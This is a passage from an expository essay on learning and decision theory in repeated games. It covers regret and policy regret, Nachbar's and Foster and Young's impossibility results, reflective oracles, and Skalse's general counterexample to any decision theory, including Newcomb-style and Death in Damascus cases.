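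*MetaCURL* (2024) states the bound in this form. A large η makes the first term small and the second large. Freund and Schapire's choice of η makes the terms equal, at about 29.4 units each in this example.

The proof assumes nothing about the opponent, who may know the rule and try to defeat it. Suppose he plays heads in 6,000 of the 10,000 rounds. The matcher would have won $2,000 by playing heads every time, so the rule wins her at least $1,882 on average. One of the two fixed moves always at least breaks even, so she can't expect to lose more than $118 to anyone. That guarantee is about a cent a round worse than the coin's, but the rule lets her exploit opponents who favor one move.

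She does need to randomise, because an opponent who could predict each move could win all 10,000 rounds. One of the two moves, played every round, would have won at least half of them, so her regret would be at least 5,000 units.

No procedure can do much better than this one. If the opponent tosses a coin every round, every procedure wins half the time on average, but by luck either always playing heads or always playing tails will turn out to do better. Over 10,000 rounds, the better of the two beats the procedure by about 40 units on average. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm, including Hedge, can improve on regret that grows like √(T log N).

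The rule can also choose among advisers instead of moves. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents it as a method for following expert advice. The bound grows slowly with the number of advisers. With 1,000 of them it is still only about 186 units over 10,000 rounds, so a player could in principle consult every decision theory ever proposed and do almost as well as the best of them. But this comparison holds only against the moves that the opponent actually made.

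### Low regret and low earnings

That qualification matters a lot in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player who uses multiplicative weights plays 10,000 rounds against tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies her previous move. Whatever tit for tat does, defecting would have earned her 1 or 2 points more than cooperating in that round, so the rule keeps lowering the weight on cooperation. After 1,000 rounds she cooperates less than 1% of the time, and tit for tat defects almost constantly in response.

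She ends up with about 10,300 points, or 1.03 a round. Always cooperating would have earned her 30,000. Yet her regret is only about 150 points, because even constant defection would have earned her little more against the moves that tit for tat actually made.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this standard is odd when opponents react. It compares a player's results with those of someone who plays different moves while the opponent keeps reacting to the original ones, which nobody could do. They imagine an algorithm that finds a move that always provokes the opponent into inflicting the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player does then. By repeating that move, the algorithm suffers the maximum loss in every later round, but its regret stays low because the alternatives it is compared with are assigned the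 same loss.

Their alternative, policy regret, compares the player's results with what she would have earned by making the same move from the start, with the opponent reacting to that instead:

Policy regret = total payoff of the best constant move, including the opponent's reactions to it − total payoff of the procedure

| Procedure, over 10,000 rounds against tit for tat | Points earned | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
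|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | about 10,300 | about 150 | about 19,700 |
| Always defect | 10,004 | 0 | 19,996 |
| Always cooperate | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

The player with the worst ordinary regret earns by far the most. Ordinary regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, just as causal theorists hold the contents of the boxes fixed in Newcomb's problem. Someone who played Newcomb's problem repeatedly and tried to minimise ordinary regret would learn to take both boxes. But causal theorists can accept policy regret in repeated play, because a player's earlier moves cause the opponent's later ones.

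### When the first move settles everything

Policy regret may be the better measure, but Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no procedure can keep it low against every opponent.

Any procedure makes some move y in the first round with a probability p above zero. An opponent can inflict the maximum loss of 1 in every later round if the first move was y, and no loss otherwise. The procedure's expected loss is then p in every round after the first, however well it learns, while a player who had made any other move from the start would have lost nothing. If there are two moves, the opponent can choose y to be the more likely first move, so that p is at least 1/2 and the procedure loses roughly 5,000 units or more on average over 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because no move after the first round affects the losses.

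Unlike a problem aimed at one decision theory, this opponent doesn't care how the player reasons. And he needn't be designed with a particular procedure in mind, because two simple opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are enough to cause trouble for all of them:

- Strict cooperates forever if you cooperate in the first round, and otherwise defects forever.
- Perverse cooperates forever if you defect in the first round, and otherwise defects forever.

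After the first round, neither Strict nor Perverse reacts to what you do, so you do best by defecting. Suppose your procedure cooperates in the first round with probability c. Ignoring that round, you average 1 + 4c a round against Strict and 5 − 4c against Perverse. Constant cooperation would have earned 3 a round from Strict, and constant defection would have earned 5 a round from Perverse. Your policy regret per round is therefore 2 − 4c against Strict and 4c against Perverse. The best compromise is to set c to 1/4, which leaves you 1 point a round short against either opponent. You can't improve on this by learning from experience, because only your first move affects the opponent's play, and you make it before you can tell which opponent you face.

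A player who expects Strict much more often than Perverse should cooperate first, and that is probably right for most real opponents. But it depends on a judgement about which opponents the player is likely to meet, and no procedure can derive that judgement from the rules of the game.

### Opponents who forget

Arora, Dekel and Tewari also showed how to keep policy regret low against opponents who react only to the last few moves. The player divides the game into blocks, makes the same move throughout each block, and gives her learning rule only each block's average result.

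Against tit for tat with blocks of 100 rounds, a block of cooperation averages 3 points a round, or 2.97 if it follows a block of defection. A block of defection averages 1 point, or 1.04 if it follows a block of cooperation. Cooperation therefore scores higher when the learning rule compares blocks, although defection scores higher in a comparison of single rounds.

Playing in blocks slows learning, because each block provides only one piece of evidence. In general, policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds with blocks of 100, their bound for a player who sees only her own payoffs limits policy regret to about 0.2 points a round, so she is sure to average at least about 2.8 against tit for tat. Over 10,000 rounds, the same bound is too loose to guarantee much.

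The method fails against an opponent who never forgives, since a single trial block of defection ends cooperation for good. Later results still require some limit on the opponent's memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), for instance, studies opponents whose behaviour depends only on the learner's most recent policies, so their response settles once she has kept the same policy for long enough.

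*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that it is sometimes impossible to keep both kinds of regret low. In its example, a player whose last two moves were the same gets 1/2 if she repeats that move and 1 if she switches. If her last two moves differed, she gets 0 whatever she does. Repeating one move forever is the best policy and earns 1/2 a round, but it has high ordinary regret because switching would have earned 1 in any given round. Alternating between two moves earns nothing but has no ordinary regret, since no move would have earned anything.

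They are more optimistic about opponents who pursue their own interests by similar means. If both players use low-regret rules that respond only gradually to recent moves, as multiplicative weights does, both also have low policy regret. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such players both drift to defection and get about 1 a round. Each still has low policy regret, because her opponent would have drifted to defection whatever she did. Low policy regret means that a player did nearly as well as she could have against the opponent she had, who may have been unable to learn to cooperate.

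### Predicting an opponent who is predicting you

Instead of adjusting weights, a player could try to work out her opponent's strategy and make the best reply to it. A strategy is a rule that specifies his move after every possible history of the game. In the standard model, she starts with a belief about his strategy, updates that belief as she watches him play, and always does what is best given her current belief.

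Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this can work well. As the survey *Belief Learning* explains, each player only needs to give a positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. Kalai and Lehrer called this a grain of truth. If both players have one, they learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

Beliefs that contain a grain of truth are hard to find when the opponent is also learning. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a simple example. Two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and each believes the other either always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. The natural best reply is to watch the opponent's first move and assume from then on that he will repeat it. But this reply isn't one of the three strategies, so both players are wrong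 about each other.

Suppose both players open with heads. Each then expects the other to play heads again, so the matcher plays heads and the mismatcher plays tails. After seeing him play heads and then tails, the matcher rules out both constant strategies and concludes that he is tossing a coin. Heads and tails are equally good against a coin, so she sees no reason to change. She keeps playing heads, he keeps playing tails, and she loses every round from the second onwards.

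Adding more strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar considers sets of strategies that are neutral between the players and their moves. Roughly, this means:

- The set doesn't depend on the payoffs.
- Both players have the same kinds of strategies available, and the names of the moves don't matter.
- If a strategy is in the set, so are trivial variants of it, such as one that plays tails wherever the original plays heads.
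- A player who gains an extra move doesn't lose any strategies.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set includes a predictable one that always makes a move the original might have made.

For example, the set of all strategies a computer program could carry out meets these conditions, and so does the set of all strategies that depend only on the last ten rounds.

Nachbar's theorem applies to infinitely repeated two-player games in which future payoffs count for less than present ones and neither player has a weakly dominant move (one that is never worse than another move and sometimes better). It shows that no beliefs can give both players these two properties:

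1. Whenever both players use strategies from the set, each learns to predict the other.
2. Each player has a best reply to her belief within the set.

For some games, the theorem requires players to be sufficiently impatient. For others, including matching pennies, it holds however patient they are.

The argument is easiest to see in matching pennies. For any predictable strategy s in the matcher's set, neutrality means that the mismatcher's set contains a strategy that does the opposite of s in every round, and so always beats it. If the matcher could learn to predict that strategy, she would come to expect to lose every future round with s, and would do better by tossing a coin. So s can't be a best reply to her belief. A strategy that randomises is a best reply only if every predictable strategy it might turn into is also one, so randomising strategies can't be best replies either.

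The players' best replies are always a little more complicated than the strategies they can learn to predict. For example, if each player thinks the other remembers at most ten rounds, each must remember more than ten to exploit the other. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) extended the result to a broader class of beliefs.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the one-round game has a dominant move. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of Kalai and Lehrer's in which two players of the repeated dilemma each believe that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to such a belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players can be right. Norman (2022) argues that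 players only need to learn to predict optimal play, not everything the other might have done. He shows that players can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games the theorem does cover, including coordination games.

### Small uncertainties about payoffs

Nachbar's result depends on which strategies players are ready to consider. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a similar conclusion for any beliefs and any method of learning. They assume instead that players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. In their example, the outcome of the game determines which player buys the other a treat, such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each treat.

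Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The underlying game has two players with opposed interests, and every Nash equilibrium gives each move a positive probability, as in matching pennies.
- Before play begins, chance shifts each payoff by a small amount drawn from a continuous range, and each player learns only her own payoffs.
- Players always choose exactly what is best given their predictions. They may be short-sighted or patient.
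- They learn only by watching each other's moves.

If the shifts are small enough, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict her opponent if the errors in her forecasts of the opponent's next-round probabilities average out to zero in the long run.

For short-sighted players, the reasoning goes as follows:

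1. If both players choose their next move for certain, one of them is about to lose. A good predictor would see this coming and switch, so for both to predict well, at least one player must be randomising.
2. A rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. If she expects heads with probability 12.7%, for instance, her four payoffs must satisfy one precise equation.
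3. Her prediction depends on what has happened so far, and after any number of rounds there are only finitely many possible histories. So only finitely many such equations could matter in a given round.
4. Chance drew her payoffs from a continuous range, so the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

Patient players are harder to deal with because they may accept a loss now to do better in later rounds. Foster and Young show that even these players would still need an exact coincidence in their payoffs.

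*Belief Learning* notes that the result applies to players who optimise exactly, not to those who accept a move that is almost the best. A player willing to give up a hundredth of a cent could randomise when her options were nearly equal, and the argument would no longer apply to her. She could also stop trying to predict her opponent and toss a coin, which still guarantees her a payoff of nearly zero because the shifts in her payoffs are small.

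### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

Two computer programs playing matching pennies face the same difficulty even if they have unlimited computing power and each other's source code. They can go on simulating each other forever, and if both predicted each other perfectly, the loser would switch and make the winner's prediction wrong.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this by giving programs access to an imaginary device. A program can query the device about whether some program, which may itself use the device, returns 1 with probability greater than p. The device outputs yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the output may be random.

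The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no could be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed.

A player can ask the oracle which of her moves has the better causal effects, and then make that move. In matching pennies, suppose the oracle's answers led the matcher to play heads more than half the time. Tails would then be better for the mismatcher, so the oracle's answers would have to make him always play tails. But then tails would be better for the matcher too, which contradicts the assumption. The answers are consistent only if each player plays heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved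 that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that each Nash equilibrium of a game has an oracle that produces it.

This gives agents that use causal decision theory a consistent way of dealing with others like them, but it doesn't improve their results. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, players with an oracle both defect. In Chicken, the oracle in effect determines who swerves.

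In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used these oracles to tackle the grain of truth problem in repeated games. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 work didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and that their own paper does.

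Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that includes everything an ordinary program could do, as well as best replies to beliefs about the set itself. Players who hold suitable beliefs over this set and always make the best reply come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose payoffs they know. If they don't know which game they are playing, they can use Thompson sampling. A player using this method picks a hypothesis at random according to how probable she finds it, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply then approaches one.

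Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this construction because the construction violates his condition on randomising strategies. No predictable strategy in the set could replace some of the strategies that use the oracle's random answers. One of these goes through a list of all programs and, in each round, does the opposite of what the oracle suggests the next program would do. Every predictable strategy in the set comes from a program on the list, so it eventually makes a move that the strategy of doing the opposite never would.

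It avoids Foster and Young's theorem in two ways. The payoffs must be computable, which rules out shifting them randomly by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has some freedom in how it sets the probabilities for programs that never finish running, enough to make two moves exactly equal in value when the players need to randomise.

These escapes require all the players to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. A shared oracle also coordinates the players' expectations before they have learned anything about each other, but that coordination is much of what a theory of learning was supposed to explain. *fixed points in mortal population games* suggests a different approach, infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent needs only a partial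 model of its opponent's behaviour.

Even where the construction works, it guarantees only that play will approach an equilibrium at some unknown time. In matching pennies, the players end up randomising evenly and averaging zero. Either player could have secured that average from the first round by tossing a coin.

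## A problem built to defeat any given decision theory

In matching pennies, a clever opponent can stop a player from doing better than average. Following a decision theory can also lead to poor results when there is no opponent. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to construct a problem of this kind for any decision theory.

Call the theory X. You may take either of two boxes, but not both. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and holds $2,000 if X doesn't. You know all this before you choose. If X always permits at least one choice, there are three possibilities:

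| What X permits | Opaque box holds | X's followers get | Someone with another theory can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clear box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

If X permits only one of the boxes, anyone who takes the other gets $1,000 more than X's followers. If X permits both, a follower may take the clear box and do as well as anyone can, or take the opaque box and get nothing. In this second case, a theory that requires taking the clear box never does worse than X and sometimes does better.

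Whoever fills the boxes only needs to work out what X permits, which must be possible if people can use X at all. They don't need to predict what you will do or know which theory you follow. If what X permits depends on a person's beliefs, they can take those into account too.

When X is functional decision theory (FDT), the agent reasons that the opaque box would be empty if her rule permitted taking it, so her rule permits only the clear box. She therefore knows that the opaque box holds $2,000, but she takes the $1,000 in the clear box. A causal agent in her place takes the $2,000.

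### Randomising and patching

Choosing at random doesn't help. If X prescribes taking the opaque box with some probability p above zero, it permits taking that box, so the box is empty. X's followers then average $1,000 × (1 − p), or $500 if they toss a fair coin.

*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a game designed to defeat randomisers. TDT is timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that resembles FDT. A predictor simulates a TDT agent many times to find out which of ten numbered boxes the agent is least likely to take, and puts $1 million in that box. If several boxes tie, the predictor picks the lowest-numbered one. The agent takes the least likely box at most 10% of the time, so she can't win more than one time in ten. The best she can do is give every box the same chance. The money then goes into box 1, and anyone with a different theory can work this out and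 win by taking that box. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent would win only one time in a hundred.

X's supporters could instead add an exception: "Follow X, except in Skalse's problem, where you take the opaque box." If the original X permits only the clear box, people who follow the amended theory get $2,000. But the amended theory also permits some choices and forbids others, so someone can build a new problem to defeat it. Adding more exceptions doesn't help, because the result is still a theory that can be defeated in the same way.

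Readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* considered a subtler patch: an agent adds a harmless comment to her source code. She can then tell that she isn't the agent the predictor simulated, treat her choice as separate from that agent's, and take the better option. One objection was that agents who treat such small differences as important might also stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, as CliqueBots do when their source code differs. Each variant would also do badly on a problem of its own.

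### Paying people to be irrational

A much cruder way to make a theory lose is to have a mind reader pay $1 million only to people she judges irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one who pays only people who follow evidential decision theory (EDT), and another who pays only people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They accept that no theory can do best in every such situation, but deny that this shows which theory is better for making decisions.

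They seem right, because the people in these situations have nothing to decide. One reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* made a similar point with "Alphabetic Decision Theory", which recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet. People who follow this theory do better than anyone else if a mind reader pays them $1,000 and tortures everyone else for a year.

In Skalse's problem, by contrast, payoffs depend only on what people do. If X permits only the clear box, a follower of X who took the opaque box anyway would get the $2,000.

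Skalse's problem also differs from Newcomb's because the boxes contain the same amount for everyone. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxers in Newcomb's problem with the familiar argument that one-boxers usually have far more money in front of them when they choose. Followers of X can't say that others had better opportunities.

The "why ain'cha rich?" argument assumes that a choice is irrational if people who make it predictably end up poorer than others facing the same problem. Since there is a version of Skalse's problem for every theory, this assumption counts against all of them, including the one the argument is meant to support.

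### What the replies cost

A defender of the argument could say that followers of different theories don't really face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two people's situations can match:

- Physically, if the possible states, acts and payoffs are the same.
- Experientially, if the two people observe the same things before choosing.
- Epistemically, if they assign the same probability to everything.

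Followers of X and of a rival theory match in the first two ways but may differ epistemically. A follower of X who imagines herself taking the opaque box has some reason to think that X permits it and that the box is empty, while a follower of the rival theory has no such reason.

But the same reply would protect two-boxers, because people who know which theory they follow also have different beliefs about the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The argument from riches would then apply only to people who can't tell what they are about to do. The reply is also less convincing once both people in Skalse's problem have worked out what X permits, because both then know how much the opaque box holds.

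Another reply is that X's advice was right even though its followers earned less, because they couldn't have earned more than $1,000 whatever X recommended. If X had recommended the opaque box, they would have got nothing. This is a better defence than comparing X's advice to refusing a lottery ticket that turns out to win. A person who refuses the ticket doesn't know the winning number, whereas everything in Skalse's problem follows from facts that the chooser knows.

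But someone who follows another theory and takes the $2,000 doesn't seem to have made a mistake. If so, two people with the same boxes and the same aims ought to choose differently just because they follow different theories. Skalse doesn't see how to spell this out, and suspects it amounts to saying that they face different problems.

Still, this reply suggests a way to rescue the argument against causal decision theory (CDT). In Newcomb's problem, CDT's followers would have been richer if CDT had recommended one-boxing, but in Skalse's problem, a theory that permits only the clear box could not have made its followers richer by permitting the other box. A defender of the argument could therefore say that a theory is wrong if its followers predictably do worse than they would have done if it had recommended something else.

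This seems to be the best reply available, but it means the argument is no longer a neutral appeal to results. The argument now depends on judging a theory by what would happen if the theory's advice changed everywhere at once, including inside the predictor. FDT evaluates choices in much the same way, so causal theorists have no reason to accept the new standard.

### Looking for a class of fair problems

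The defender could also say Skalse's problem is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They hope some theory does at least as well as every rival in all fair problems, and they say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

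FDT does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem and better than EDT in a case called XOR blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. EDT recommends paying because, once she has the letter, paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. FDT and CDT recommend refusing, because paying doesn't get rid of termites. If the rumour has a 1% chance of being true, people who would pay lose $990 more on average than people who would refuse.

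But Skalse's problem seems fair by this definition. An FDT agent's beliefs about the boxes are accurate, the payoff depends only on which box she takes, and she still gets $1,000 less than a causal agent would.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game, which punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of an FDT agent. They consider this unfair to FDT and suggest comparing an FDT agent's result in this game with a causal agent's result in a matching game that uses a copy of the causal agent. But they admit that they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

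A natural way to apply the same rule to every theory in Skalse's problem is to empty the opaque box whenever the chooser's own theory permits taking it. No one who follows their theory can then get more than $1,000. But because the contents of the box depend on the chooser's theory, two people may face different boxes. Causal theorists can therefore complain of unequal opportunities, just as they do in Newcomb's problem.

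Excluding problems that single out one theory isn't enough. Readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* discussed a variation in which the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a causal agent or a TDT agent. It puts $1 million in a closed box if the simulated agent takes only that box, and nothing if the simulated agent also takes a clear box containing $1,000. TDT agents take only the closed box and average $500,000, while causal agents take both and average $501,000, even though the predictor treats the two theories alike. If TDT agents took both boxes too, everyone would get just $1,000.

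Something similar can happen without a predictor. Suppose half of a population follows FDT and half follows CDT, and strangers meet at random to play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An FDT agent knows that half the people she might meet reason just as she does. She averages 1.5 if the FDT agents all cooperate and gets 1 if they all defect, so she cooperates. The CDT agents defect and average 3.

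A supporter of FDT could propose a different comparison, in which half of your partners share your theory, whatever it is, and the other half always defect. FDT agents then average 1.5 and causal agents get 1. This comparison lets the population change with the theory. Causal agents do better if we hold the population fixed, so each side can say that its own comparison is the fair one.

One reader suggested calling a problem unfair if the most you can win differs from the most that any agent can win. This would exclude Skalse's problem, but to apply the test we have to know how much a person could have won. Soares and Fallenstein point out that we can't identify the best available act by maximising expected utility unless we have a method for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about this method. According to FDT, a two-boxer could have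 won $1 million, so Newcomb's problem is fair. CDT implies that she couldn't have won it if the box in front of her was already empty, so the problem is unfair. We therefore can't use the test to choose between the theories, because we need a decision theory to apply it.

For each problem where payoffs depend only on the act, some theory recommends an act with the highest payoff, but no single theory does so in every such problem.

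### Choices that count against themselves

In the version of Skalse's problem built from CDT, a causal agent also can't settle on an accurate belief about the opaque box if whoever fills the boxes takes her beliefs into account. Suppose she thinks the opaque box is full with probability q. If q is above 1/2, CDT permits only the opaque box, which is therefore empty. If q is below 1/2, CDT permits only the clear box, so the opaque box is full. If q is exactly 1/2, CDT permits both, and the opaque box is again empty.

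The same kind of instability arises in an old story, Death in Damascus. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, as Death had planned. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000, the journey costs $1,000, and Death predicts people perfectly.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
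|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Damascus** | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| **Flee to Aleppo** | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

EDT and FDT recommend staying, because Death will be wherever the man goes and staying saves him $1,000. A causal agent who expects to stay thinks Death will come to Damascus, so he prefers to flee, but once he expects to flee, he prefers to stay. He is indifferent only when he thinks he is 50.05% likely to stay, which makes each option worth $499,500 by his own calculation. If he chooses with those odds, he wastes $1,000 on the journey about half the time.

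Yudkowsky and Soares then offer him, for $1, a coin whose toss Death can't predict. If he lets the coin decide where he goes, he really does have a 50% chance of surviving. But he calculates that tossing the coin is worth $499,500, the same as his other options, so he won't pay the dollar, even though he knows he will certainly die without the coin. This is a serious objection to CDT, and it doesn't depend on comparing him with anyone luckier.

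Choosing only ratifiable options doesn't solve the problem, because sometimes there are none. An option is ratifiable if, supposing you have chosen it, no other option would have better expected effects. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither option is. The same is true of Gallow's two doors, where a fairly reliable predictor puts $100 behind whichever door it expects you not to open. As soon as you decide on one door, the other looks better, so a rule that permits only ratifiable options would forbid you to open either. Skalse requires a satisfactory theory to always permit something, which rules this one out.

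A more flexible rule is to make a ratifiable choice when there is one and use some other standard when there isn't. Spencer and Wells reject this rule because of an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which you choose one of three shells and a reliable predictor has already put money under them.

| | Predicted J | Predicted K | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shell J pays** | $1 | $0 | $0 |
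| **Shell K pays** | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| **Shell L pays** | $0 | $10 | $9 |

If you decide on K, you should expect L to pay a dollar more, and vice versa. J is the only ratifiable choice, so the rule requires you to take it. People who take J usually get $1, while people who take K or L usually get $9. The rule would require even someone who is confident that she won't choose J to take it, although she thinks it is worth the least.

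### The left-handed button

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think it is sometimes rational to choose a causally dominated option, one that does worse than some alternative no matter how things outside your control turn out.

In their example, you can press a white button or a black one, and you receive the contents of the box of the same colour. Yesterday, a predictor put $100 in the box she expected you not to choose and left the other empty. You get an extra $5 if you press with your right hand, but she correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses and only 50% of left-handed ones.

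Wherever the money is, pressing a button with your right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with your left. CDT therefore never recommends using your left hand. Yet people who use their right hand average $15 (0.1 × $100 + $5), while those who use their left average $50. Everyone chooses in a room that contains $105, so their surroundings don't explain the gap. Spencer and Wells conclude that people who use their right hand end up with less because they choose irrationally.

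To explain how this fits with two-boxing, Spencer and Wells argue that a standard can guide your choice only if you can know both which option you will choose and that it is best by that standard. In Newcomb's problem, you can decide to take both boxes and still know that this pays more than taking one. But if you decide to press the white button with your right hand, you should think that the money is probably in the black box, so CDT can't guide you, and they say you don't have to follow it. They propose using the most causally detailed measure of value that can still guide you.

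Situations like this also arise without a predictor. In another of their examples, a commuter can take a ferry or one of two highways. Each day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but she doesn't know which is which. If other commuters think as she does, the highway she decides to take will probably be the slow one. Whichever highway she leans toward, the other looks better, so she may do best to take the ferry.

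Spencer and Wells also offer a new argument for two-boxing. They argue that you should choose an option if you know it would actually pay the most and would still know this after choosing it. Taking both boxes meets this condition. Arif Ahmed suggested to them that one-boxers could reject the idea that the best choice is the one that would actually pay the most, and instead judge a choice by what the person making it would expect from it if she knew every fact that her choice gives no evidence about.

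Spencer and Wells find this implausible. In the game where a person can take $40 or gamble on one of two other boxes, suppose the first of those boxes holds $100. The best choice is surely that box, but by Ahmed's standard it is the $40. The objection has some force, but it assumes that what is already in the boxes determines which choice is best, and one-boxers have a reason to doubt that.

Spencer and Wells's approach handles these cases better than standard CDT does, but Skalse's construction still works against it. If their theory recommends an option in every problem, someone can use that recommendation to decide what to put in an opaque box.

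### Whether any theory is best

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no fact about which decision theory is best. It compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language, as opposed to one about the chemical structure of benzene. A better theory seems to be one that gets better results, but the essay lists eight things that this could mean, including these:

- If a miracle overrode a person's programming at the moment of choice, which act would pay more? In Newcomb's problem the answer is two-boxing, because the predictor didn't foresee the miracle, so CDT does best by this measure.
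- Do people who actually make the choices a theory favours end up better off? EDT does best by this measure, almost by definition.
- Do people who use the theory to make decisions end up better off? That depends partly on whether anyone rewards or punishes them for using it.
- Which way of reasoning should programmers build into an AI system? That depends on the problems the system will face.

According to the essay, once someone specifies which of these questions they are asking, decision theorists have nothing left to argue about.

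One reader replied that people before modern chemistry might also have thought there was no best way to describe materials, only different descriptions for different purposes. Modern chemistry then proved far more useful than any of them, and decision theory might make similar progress. Another compared decision theories to mathematical models of computers. Researchers can prove that some of these models are more powerful than others, so perhaps they could show that some decision theories are simply better. A third reader objected that calling one theory "simply better" still requires a standard for comparing them.

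Skalse's construction supports part of the sceptical view. If we judge theories by results, and count every problem in which payoffs depend only on the act, no theory does at least as well as all its rivals in every problem. Even silly theories sometimes win. For example, if X permits only the clear box, someone who always takes the option that comes last in the alphabet takes the opaque box and gets $2,000. But this doesn't make all theories equally good. It also isn't a problem for philosophers who never thought that a theory's truth depends on how much its followers earn, such as causal theorists who already believe that rational people can end up poor.

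People who do care about results can still rank theories if they know how often agents will face each problem. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor and $10,000 in the clear box, FDT agents average $790,000 more than causal agents. In the version of Skalse's problem built from FDT, they get $1,000 less. FDT therefore earns more overall unless its followers face the second problem more than 790 times as often as the first. *Problematic Problems for TDT* ends by asking which kind of problem agents are more likely to face. Someone who expected to face only the second problem would gain $1,000 each time by giving up FDT beforehand.

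Even this ranking depends partly on the theories, because how people choose can affect which problems they face. For instance, a blackmailer who can predict his victims' responses rarely threatens people who would refuse to pay.
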